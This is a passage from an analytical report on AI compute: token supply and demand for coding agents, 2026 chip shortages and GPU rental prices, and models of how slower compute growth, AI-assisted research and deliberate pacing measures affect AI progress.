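| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 tokens a second | 770 tokens a second |
| 2,000 | 3.0 seconds | 667,000 tokens a second | 330 tokens a second |

Beyond about 870 users, the rack is doing as much arithmetic as it can, so adding more only makes everyone wait longer. These speeds are theoretical, and real ones are much lower.

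Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all in one pass. It triples decode speed but doesn't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

### Why agents need so much more

A coding agent repeatedly rereads source files, test results and its own earlier work. Epoch AI cites data showing that an average request has about 6,000 input tokens but an average agentic coding request has about 25,000, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

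Longer inputs add work in both stages. In prefill, the model compares each token with the ones before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. An input 16 times as long needs 256 times as many. In decode, the KV cache grows in proportion to the input, from about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens to 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. At that length, the caches of about 110 users hold as much data as the whole model, and the rack has to read all of that data each time it writes the next token for these users.

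Successive steps of an agent's task share most of their input, so operators can save some of the arithmetic by keeping the cache from one step to the next instead of repeating prefill. But SemiAnalysis reports that the caches from long conversations fill the high-bandwidth memory, which forces operators to move them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and fetch them back quickly. Agents that launch several short-lived helpers also cause sudden bursts of demand. Epoch AI's model treats every request as a single exchange, so it probably overstates the arithmetic that agents need and understates the memory.

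Analysts have begun to measure capacity for this kind of work directly. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. The Inference Performance Index in Epoch AI's *AI chips* compares chips by their memory and their links to other chips as well as their arithmetic. Li used this index to estimate how fast capacity for agents has grown.

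### How many tokens can the world produce?

Epoch AI estimated the world's supply of tokens by assuming that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips, was serving Kimi K2.6 at a speed of at least 35 tokens a second per user. Those chips had about 40% of the world's AI compute. Leaving out the other 60% lowers the estimate, while assuming that none of the 3.4 million chips are used for research raises it.

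Epoch AI then corrected its theory with data from InferenceX, a public benchmark that, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, tests many kinds of AI chips and the software that runs on them. Epoch AI used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6, and adjusted three numbers until its predictions fitted the measured speeds. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

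The uncorrected theory overestimated the speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less for the busiest systems. The correction cut the estimate for a GB200 rack, including speculative decoding, from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The largest tests ran on systems much smaller than a full rack, so the corrected figure is still an extrapolation.

The resulting world supply is 20 billion output tokens a second for 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion for 25,000-token inputs and 0.5 billion for 128,000-token inputs.

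### How many do people want?

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. That figure very likely includes input, so only about 130 million of those tokens might be output. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second, which would include roughly 560 million output tokens at the same ratio. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could have served all of that, whether inputs were 8,000 or 25,000 tokens long.

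Epoch AI's main demand estimate starts from software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out at about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 47% of all engineers used AI at Meta's rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If they each spent $300 a day, they would need about 4 billion. The upper figure is generous, because $300 is a limit and few people spend their whole allowance every day.

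Epoch AI finds that supply grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the token counts from Google and Exponential View have both grown about tenfold. Suppose demand in late 2025 was 1 billion tokens a second, near the middle of the range in proportional terms, and supply was 6 billion. Demand gains on supply by a factor of 10/3.4 each year, so the gap closes in

ln 6 / ln(10/3.4) ≈ 1.7 years

That would be around August 2027. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year, as Li found for agents, the gap closes in about 2.3 years, in spring 2028. The table repeats the calculation for each input length, with demand held at 1 billion.

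| Input length | Supply in late 2025 | Time to shortage if supply grows 3.4-fold a year | If it grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion a second | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion a second | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion a second | Already short | Already short |

There may therefore have been too little computing power for work with very long inputs from the start. If only half of the assumed demand had inputs of 128,000 tokens, that half alone would have needed every chip in the estimate.

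Daily peaks in demand also make shortages start sooner. If demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, supply in the middle row is only three times peak demand. If demand then grows 3.4-fold a year, the first shortages come after about a year, in late 2026.

The tenfold growth in demand is the weakest number here. Google can only process as many tokens as its chips can handle, so if it processed ten times as many, its own supply must have grown tenfold too. More efficient software, smaller models and busier chips presumably accounted for the growth that didn't come from adding chips. The calculation needs the growth in demand for a model of a fixed size, which nobody knows. If that demand grew fivefold a year, it would take 4.6 years to close the 25,000-token gap with supply growing 3.4-fold a year, and more than 20 years with supply growing 4.6-fold. The dates when demand overtakes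 supply are therefore useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but they aren't forecasts.

### Rationing in spring 2026

The world total is also a poor guide to any one company's supply. Anthropic can run out of chips while others have plenty, and it had the most visible trouble. SemiAnalysis dates the surge in demand to December 2025, when it says AI agents "began to really work".

By March, Anthropic was struggling to keep Claude available. The blogger Martin Alderson recorded that Claude's website had been up for 98.92% of the previous 30 days, which amounts to almost eight hours of disruption. Anthropic reduced how much its Opus 4.6 model thinks by default, temporarily removed some older models from its coding tool, Claude Code, and turned off suggested prompts. Alderson says Anthropic admitted that it was degrading its products to free up compute.

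Late that month, some heavy users reported hitting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent software OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Around the same time, OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding tool, Codex, had grown to four million developers a week.

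Not all of these events are equally good evidence of a shortage.

| Event | What companies or their staff said | What observers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outages | Staff blamed growth that was hard to forecast | People leaving ChatGPT caused a one-time spike |
| Tighter limits at peak hours | Anthropic announced the change | Other providers would soon do the same |
| Block on outside tools | Anthropic announced the change | It was short of chips, rather than protecting its revenue |
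| Closure of Sora | OpenAI announced the closure | It needed Sora's chips for Codex |

The peak-hour limits are the clearest evidence of a shortage, because a company with spare chips at those hours would have no reason to turn paying customers away. Sora's closure is the weakest evidence. Generating video takes a lot of compute, but a product can also close because it loses money or too few people use it.

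Demand also exceeded supply in China, where Alibaba Cloud's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company couldn't install servers as fast as customers wanted them. Four months later, Alderson found Alibaba's main model producing about 6 tokens a second on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will accept. Alderson's explanation is plausible: too many customers were sharing too few chips. But slow software could look the same from outside.

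Most companies held their subscription prices steady and added more expensive tiers, such as OpenAI's $200-a-month plan. Heim thinks they preferred usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product. He expects companies to rely more on higher prices eventually.

### Chip rents rise, then fall

Rents are a better record of the shortage than complaints from users. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April, launched an index of one-year rents for the H100, based on a survey of buyers and cloud companies. According to the investor site Parameter, H100 rents rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early April that some companies were paying more than the current rate to reserve chips for later.

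The rise continued into the autumn. Hourly H100 rents on the trading platform Ornn went up from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Rents for a four-year-old chip normally fall as better ones come out, but these rose, apparently because companies couldn't get enough of the newer chips. On October 1 the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17–21%, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

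Rents then fell. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives Ornn's rents for late November and the size of each fall. The peaks in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Chip | September 7 | Autumn peak | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | $4.56 an hour | $7.77 | $6.53 |
| Nvidia B200 | $6.75 an hour | $9.95 | $9.07 |
| Nvidia B300 | No figure | $14.30 | $10.87 |

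Rents had risen very steeply and then fallen only part of the way back. Renting an H200 still cost about 43% more than in early September, and a B200 about 34% more.

Rents on longer contracts may have fallen further. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays a report that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped by 30–40% within weeks. One buyer, the chief executive of Featherless AI, described a smaller fall, saying three- to five-year contracts were 20% below October's average. Price indexes can also differ because they use different data. Ornn uses completed deals, while SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index built mainly from prices collected online, with survey data added only for the H100.

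The report gives three causes: the new US export rule left a temporary surplus of chips in America, borrowing became more expensive, and delays to data centres reduced demand for chips. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) offers some support for the first. It reports that sellers are refusing to supply rental companies that serve Chinese customers, which would push those companies to look for customers elsewhere. To that extent, chips became easier for other customers to rent because Chinese firms had less access to them.

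The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". If delays to data centres are the cause, the unsold servers could be a sign that power is becoming a tighter limit than chips, and they could pile up while users still faced limits on their use of AI.

### SpaceX and its largest tenant

SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites and now rents out AI chips on a large scale, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Large customers were already paying about that much, so small customers were no longer paying extra because of scarcity. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's reply that only groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has an obvious interest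 in saying so, but training a large model does need thousands of closely linked chips, while most inference doesn't.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic wouldn't renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. The amounts involved suggest that Anthropic's demand isn't falling, and the company seems to be giving up old chips while it takes on many more new ones. At the $5 an hour that SpaceX now asks for each H200, those chips would bring in about $180 million a month. That is about 6% of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic will pay SpaceX once it has received everything in its contract, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year.

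The longer-term outlook is less clear. An Anthropic executive told analysts that the SpaceX agreement would end by mid-2027, but Musk says Anthropic will very probably want more.

Some smaller developers have too many chips. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month is reselling capacity it has rented. Much of this capacity sits idle between training runs, so it is a sign of overbooking for training and only weak evidence of how many people want to use AI.

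### Was it only software development?

Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that computing power ran short in the first half of 2026 because AI suddenly succeeded in "really just one use case, software development". Software development is a fairly small field, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. On this view, the shortage is temporary and tokens will eventually become a cheap commodity.

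The evidence supports Evans's explanation of the cause. Programming's share of AI queries rose from 11% to about 50% in a year, according to OpenRouter figures reprinted by IT-Online, and Anthropic, which depends heavily on programmers, had the worst trouble. November's lower rents also fit the idea that supply can catch up. Providers could afford to pass on the savings, since inference reportedly earns gross margins of 40–50%.

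But a shortage caused by one small group of users could easily come back if other groups start working the same way. Evans also says that today's infrastructure couldn't support an equally successful consumer product at any price. Alderson puts the number of professional and managerial workers worldwide at more than 500 million. If 500 million of them each used as many tokens as a Meta employee, they would need about 5.8 billion output tokens a second, nearly all of the late-2025 supply for 25,000-token inputs. If that supply grew 3.4- to 4.6-fold in a year, it would reach 20 to 28 billion tokens a second, plenty to meet this demand with a model like Kimi K2.6.

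Larger models and longer inputs use up that margin quickly. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of that price is profit, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve as Kimi K2.6. With 128,000-token inputs, the late-2026 supply would be enough for 150 to 200 million people to use Kimi K2.6 as heavily as Meta's employees use AI. If the model were as expensive to serve as GPT-5.5, the supply would be enough for only 40 to 53 million people, not many more than the world's 30 million software engineers.

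## If computing power grows more slowly, how much does AI progress slow?

A slowdown in chip production would take time to reach the leading developers, because they can outbid the rest of the industry for chips. Once it reached them, AI progress would probably slow, but estimates of how much differ widely. In a simple model from 2025, progress is proportional to the growth of compute. Progress then sped up in 2026 without a matching rise in compute, apparently in part because AI systems now do much of the research.

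### The leading developers' share of compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but they used much of it to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements to show, so their frontier AI labs probably used about 15% of the world's total. The five developers with the most compute therefore probably used less than half of the world's supply. Smaller developers, companies running open models, and AI for video, biology and robotics probably used most of the rest.

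Leading AI companies' compute has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the world's supply.

Spending in 2026 suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are both still gaining share. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's spending on compute would triple in 2026, to $50 billion. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so triple the money would normally buy nearly four times the compute. In 2026 the money probably bought less, because chip rents rose.

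OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3 million H100e between them at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year, they will have 12 million at the end of 2026 and 48 million at the end of 2027. The 9 million they would add in 2026 is about 27% of the 33 million H100e that chip designers should sell that year. They would need another 36 million in 2027, and whether they can get that many depends on how fast sales grow.

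| Growth in world chip sales in 2027 | H100e sold | Share that OpenAI and Anthropic would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as in recent years | 83 million | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 50 million | 73% |
| None | 33 million | More than all of them |

A mild slowdown in 2027 could therefore leave both companies growing at full speed, with fewer new chips left for everyone else. If chip sales stopped growing, both companies would have to slow down too, or take over chips that other companies already use.

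### A model of compute and progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, run a model on the tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

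Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model starts with an equation for the time horizon, Y:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used to train the model. A is the quality of the developer's algorithms, meaning its training methods and model designs. If A doubles, each FLOP achieves as much as two did before. The function F converts the product of A and C into a time horizon.

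A second equation, borrowed from the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A races ahead of E, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. If A falls behind, progress speeds up. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the two in step:

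growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here is on a logarithmic scale, so fourfold growth is twice as fast as twofold growth. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. If a developer always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates up to 2025, which implies that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

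Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. Together these give a multiplier of about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should grow about 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven months METR measured.

In the model, only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to it, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They don't estimate what would happen if AI systems also did research.

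### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models trained with the same methods should fall on a straight line when their horizons and training compute are plotted on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for different model families. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

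A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, explaining about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each family a different starting level on each benchmark (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). Some of the misfit came from Meta's decision to train every Llama model on the same text, which left the largest model with relatively little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. At this slope, ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

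Two families are a small sample, and the line flattens slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, a compute slowdown would delay progress more, because each further gain in the horizon would need more compute than the last. Allowing for it lengthens the forecast delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven. The test also covers only the link between training compute and the horizon, not whether experimental compute limits the discovery of better methods, which is the assumption most critics would dispute.

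Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own spending up to 2030. In their model, AI can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its past rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longest for the hardest milestones because more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth.

The slowdown in those projections begins around 2028. Until then, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before, so the model predicts almost no delay by the end of 2027. The four-year delay comes from OpenAI's spending plans for the end of the decade and is not an estimate of the effect of the 2026 chip and power shortages.

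### A slowdown in 2027, worked through

The same model can show what an earlier slowdown would do. METR's latest measurement is a better starting point than the old trend of doubling every seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

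Suppose the leading developers' research compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to 2.5-fold. If horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth, the doubling time lengthens to

3.6 months × ln 4 / ln 2.5 ≈ 5.4 months

The horizon then grows about 4.6-fold in a year. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Gain in a year |
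|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| 3-fold | 4.5 months | 6.2-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 months | 4.6-fold |
| 1.6-fold | 10.6 months | 2.2-fold |

The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder set. A tenfold gain would raise that to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, while a 4.6-fold gain would raise it to 124 hours, or about three working weeks.

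This is an illustration, not a forecast. Even if the model is right, the full effect wouldn't appear by the end of 2027. Algorithmic progress takes months to adjust to a change in experimental compute, and developers then need time to train and release models that use the new methods. A slowdown that began in January 2027 would mostly affect models released late that year and in 2028.

### Why progress sped up without more compute

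The model underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. With research compute growing about fourfold a year, it implies a doubling time of nearly seven months, about twice what Kinniment and colleagues measured. The wider supply of chips shows no sign of a speed-up either, because sales of new AI compute have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023.

Some of the change could come from the measurements. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had timed human experts on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a leading model, the upper end of the likely range was 2.3 times the central estimate. But the longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 4.2 months on average. The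 tasks changed in between, but that change could explain the whole gain only if the tasks had become far easier for models.

A larger share of the world's chips could also have let the leaders speed up. They had more money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a tenfold yearly gain in the horizon would require research compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. No estimate of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute growth comes close, so a larger share can explain only part of the speed-up.

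Better training methods are a stronger explanation for how the acceleration began. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, was built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the new methods made models much better at some kinds of work, but not all.

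Such gains can run out. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase it much faster than their total supply of chips. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending. By November 2026, METR's measurements showed no slowdown. Something else may have kept progress fast, and research done by AI is the leading candidate.

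### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the best available evidence on this question, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From mid-August to late October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR researchers worked inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

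The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

| What METR included or varied | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
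| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to defend the view that its progress has been steady apart from a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that view would be reasonable for someone who looked only at the company's public models.

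METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. This weighs heavily against the explanation that Anthropic simply got a larger share of the world's chips.

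Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited the researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

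METR's original report in March 2025 noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though this was based on only six data points. AI systems contributed little to research then, so new training methods are the likelier cause of that first speed-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI's contribution to research became the main cause during 2026. If so, growth in compute is a poorer guide to progress than it was when Whitfill and colleagues built their model.

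### Can research labour replace experimental compute?

A researcher with few chips can still choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before they waste a run, and learn more from small tests. AI systems can do much more of this than people can. But some ideas can only be judged by training a model with them, which requires chips.

Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula research output = compute^(1−α) × labour^α, where a larger α means that labour matters more. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives labour roughly two thirds of the weight and compute one third. Their main model in effect sets α to zero, far below that estimate, so output depends on compute alone.

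| What research depends on | Output with half the compute | Output with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds labour, one third compute | 79% | 4.6 times |
| Labour and compute equally | 71% | 3.2 times |
| Compute alone | 50% | No change |

The formula may overstate the contribution of labour, because it lets extra labour keep helping however few chips there are. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour and compute can replace each other, and two versions of their analysis gave opposite results. Labour could readily replace compute in one version, but when they allowed for experiments growing larger as frontier models do, adding more of either helped little without more of the other.

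*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that METR's assessment rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck. Labour grew faster because of AI, the growth of compute didn't speed up, and progress still roughly doubled its pace. If compute alone set the pace, the extra labour would have made no difference. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which would keep progress tied to compute however good AI researchers become.

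*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra labour the doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times as fast after allowing for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

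With the two-thirds weight for labour, the same speed-up in algorithms would require only about three to five times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's larger figure comes partly from assuming that compute matters more. Someone who thinks labour easily replaces compute should believe that AI has helped researchers less than tenfold so far.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, based an estimate on how much code Anthropic's contributors merge, which was eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. AI systems often write longer code than people do, so the true gain could be smaller, but the estimate also leaves out AI's help with work other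 than coding.

All this evidence comes from a period when the leading developers' compute was growing very quickly. It shows that more labour helps when experimental compute is also rising. Using labour to make up for a lack of compute would be harder. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting that conclusion.

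AI labour also needs chips. Unlike human researchers, thousands of AI agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. A shortage would therefore limit both experiments and the agents meant to make up for the lost experiments, unless the agents came to need less compute.

Even perfect replacement wouldn't remove the need for training compute. By the slope Whitfill and colleagues found, fourfold annual growth in training compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.9 a year without better algorithms, and 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 1.5. If algorithms kept improving at their current pace, a slowdown from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would reduce the yearly gain in the horizon from tenfold to about eightfold. If experimental compute alone drove algorithmic progress, the gain would fall to 4.6-fold. Given the evidence from Anthropic, a figure between these two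 is more likely than either, at least while AI's contribution to research keeps growing.

### A deliberate delay for comparison

Developers can also slow down on purpose. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

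Delaying a training run by six weeks sets progress back so little because researchers keep running experiments in the meantime, and the run can use whatever they learn. In terms of the model above, Anthropic is postponing one use of C while E keeps improving A.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei has proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimated how long such waits would delay the full automation of AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a stricter rule that would let developers use no more than 15% of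 their compute for capabilities research from January 2027.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
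| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | A runaway acceleration of AI progress | About a year |

The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has some reason to find milder measures inadequate. Gould and Bostock's figures come from the same model, so they aren't an independent check. The ranking is still easy to explain, because a waiting period delays the use of the newest AI model for research but lets the lab keep using the previous one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a waiting period to bring more of its benefits later.

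A chip shortage is more like the cap, because it takes compute away from experiments as well as final training runs. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that research compute by about three quarters. At fourfold annual growth, the company would need about a year to recover, which matches their estimate of the delay. A slowdown in chip supply would cause a shorter delay. If a developer's compute grew 2.5-fold instead of fourfold for one year, the developer would end the year with about 38% less compute than expected, and would be about four months behind once fourfold growth resumed.

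## How do shortages change what developers build, and where?

A developer that runs short of chips has to decide which work to cut. Final training runs use little of its compute, so most of the cuts have to come from experiments or from serving customers. It can also look for more compute, or get more out of the chips it has. Some of these responses let the world's chips do more useful work, while others give one developer more compute by leaving less for another.

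### Dividing a fixed supply

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs for its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether this was unusual. They looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP in each company's final runs and converted them into dollars, using typical chip rental prices and the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice.

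The middle column of this table is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for company spending, except for OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, so they are less reliable.

| Company | R&D share of compute spending | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About half in 2025, more in 2024 | 9.6% (2024) |
| Anthropic | 60% in 2025 | No estimate |
| MiniMax | 79% in the first three quarters of 2025 | 22.6% |
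| Z.ai | 95% in the first half of 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. All the shares are of spending rather than FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

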